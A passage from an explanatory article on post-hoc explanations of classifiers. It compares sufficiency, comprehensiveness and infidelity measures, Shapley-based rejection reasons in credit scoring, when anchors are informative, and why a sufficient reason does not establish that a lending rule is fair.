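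Newer networks still differ from one another. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compared 15 image classifiers, some with over a billion parameters, and found that their minimal sufficient pixel sets differed in size and position on the same image. Larger models tended to need fewer pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation with all other pixels masked, so strictly speaking, the explanation describes how the classifier treats a masked image.

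### Measures that disagree

Sufficiency and necessity are different requirements, so measures based on them can rank different explanations highest. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature input that a classifier gives a score of 1 (rescaled here from 20). The table compares three explanations that each select two features.

| Selected features | Score from these alone | Score from the rest | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
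|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 come first on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 come first on comprehensiveness. A third measure, infidelity, compares the importance an explanation gives each feature with the fall in score when that feature alone is removed. The score falls by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for features 1 to 4, so the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on infidelity, though it comes last on both other measures. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the example doesn't depend on an erratic classifier.

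Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the measures is mistaken. A list of features can mean either that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, so one has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a measure.

Their example comes from consumer credit, where researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons for a rejection by Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting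 either named factor. If the figure for credit use was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

If a sufficiency score measures how informative a rationale is, models should learn more from rationales with good scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested this using human rationales on six data sets and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. It found no reliable relationship between the score and either how well a model learned to identify the rationale's words or how much the model improved when trained to attend to them.

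For individual texts, the relationship was often the opposite of the expected one. The models tended to classify texts correctly more often when the rationale alone was a poor substitute for the full text. The study concludes that the score measures the influence of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale. But some of this pattern follows from the formula, because a very high score requires a high probability for the correct class on the full text, and the model is usually right in those cases.

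### Faithful but uninformative

The explanation "the classifier rejected you because it rejected you" is faithful but useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define informative explanations in a way that excludes it. A user starts with a class of possible classifiers, such as all decision trees. Learning the decision for one input rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a large enough random sample of other inputs, the remaining classifiers can produce fewer patterns of outputs on that sample than the classifiers that were possible before the explanation.

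They apply this to anchors, which are rules that give ranges for some of an input's features. An anchor's precision is how often inputs that satisfy the rule receive the same decision as the input being explained. An anchor for an approved loan might be "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", with a precision of 95%.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues prove that anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative. A deep tree can place each of any finite number of applicants in a tiny separate region, so it can give them any decisions and still have exactly the stated precision over the whole range. If the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, anchors of any precision become informative. An anchor with 100% precision is informative even without such a limit, because it fixes the decision throughout a region that contains other applicants.

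The result depends on counting only what a user can rule out with certainty. If the anchor has 95% precision, a random applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of approval. The chance that five such applicants would all be rejected is about 1 in 3 million, but the definition still counts that outcome as possible. The anchor can be very informative about other decisions when information is measured in bits.

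Perfect precision is also hard to verify by sampling. Even if 1,000 random applicants who satisfy a rule all receive the same decision, its precision could still be 99.7%, because a rule with that precision would pass this test about one time in twenty. When features are continuous, a sufficient reason that fixes exact values, such as an income of 41,250.17, may apply to nobody else. An anchor's guarantee is useful for other inputs because the anchor specifies ranges instead of exact values.

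### What a verified subset does establish

In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be perfectly faithful, because any simplification of a model's reasoning loses something and so must be wrong on some inputs. They called for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of rejecting methods because of one counterexample.

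Their later paper makes a claim that can be checked, that the rationale is evidence supporting the decision, though not necessarily all the evidence the predictor used. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then picks some words as the rationale, and the system verifies that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. To prepare the predictor for this check, they also train it on texts with random words hidden. The selector cannot influence the decision because it acts afterwards.

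Zheng, Booth and colleagues object that the check runs the predictor on unfamiliar, incomplete text, where its output may be arbitrary. Training the predictor on randomly masked text reduces this problem, but a selector may still exploit the predictor's mistakes, as with EVAL-X.

A sufficient reason supports a stronger conclusion because it guarantees the decision. If low income is a sufficient reason for rejecting a loan application, changing other entries on the form cannot help the applicant as long as the income stays the same. This is true however the classifier computes its decision.

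A sufficient reason does not show that the lender's rule is fair. Suppose the lender rejects all applicants with low incomes and all women. For a woman with a low income, low income is a sufficient reason, and the lender could truthfully tell her that a man with the same income would have been rejected too. Her sex is also a sufficient reason, but a notice that gives only one reason can omit it. A list of every minimal sufficient reason would include her sex. A notice to a woman with a high income would have to give her sex, because it would be the only sufficient reason.
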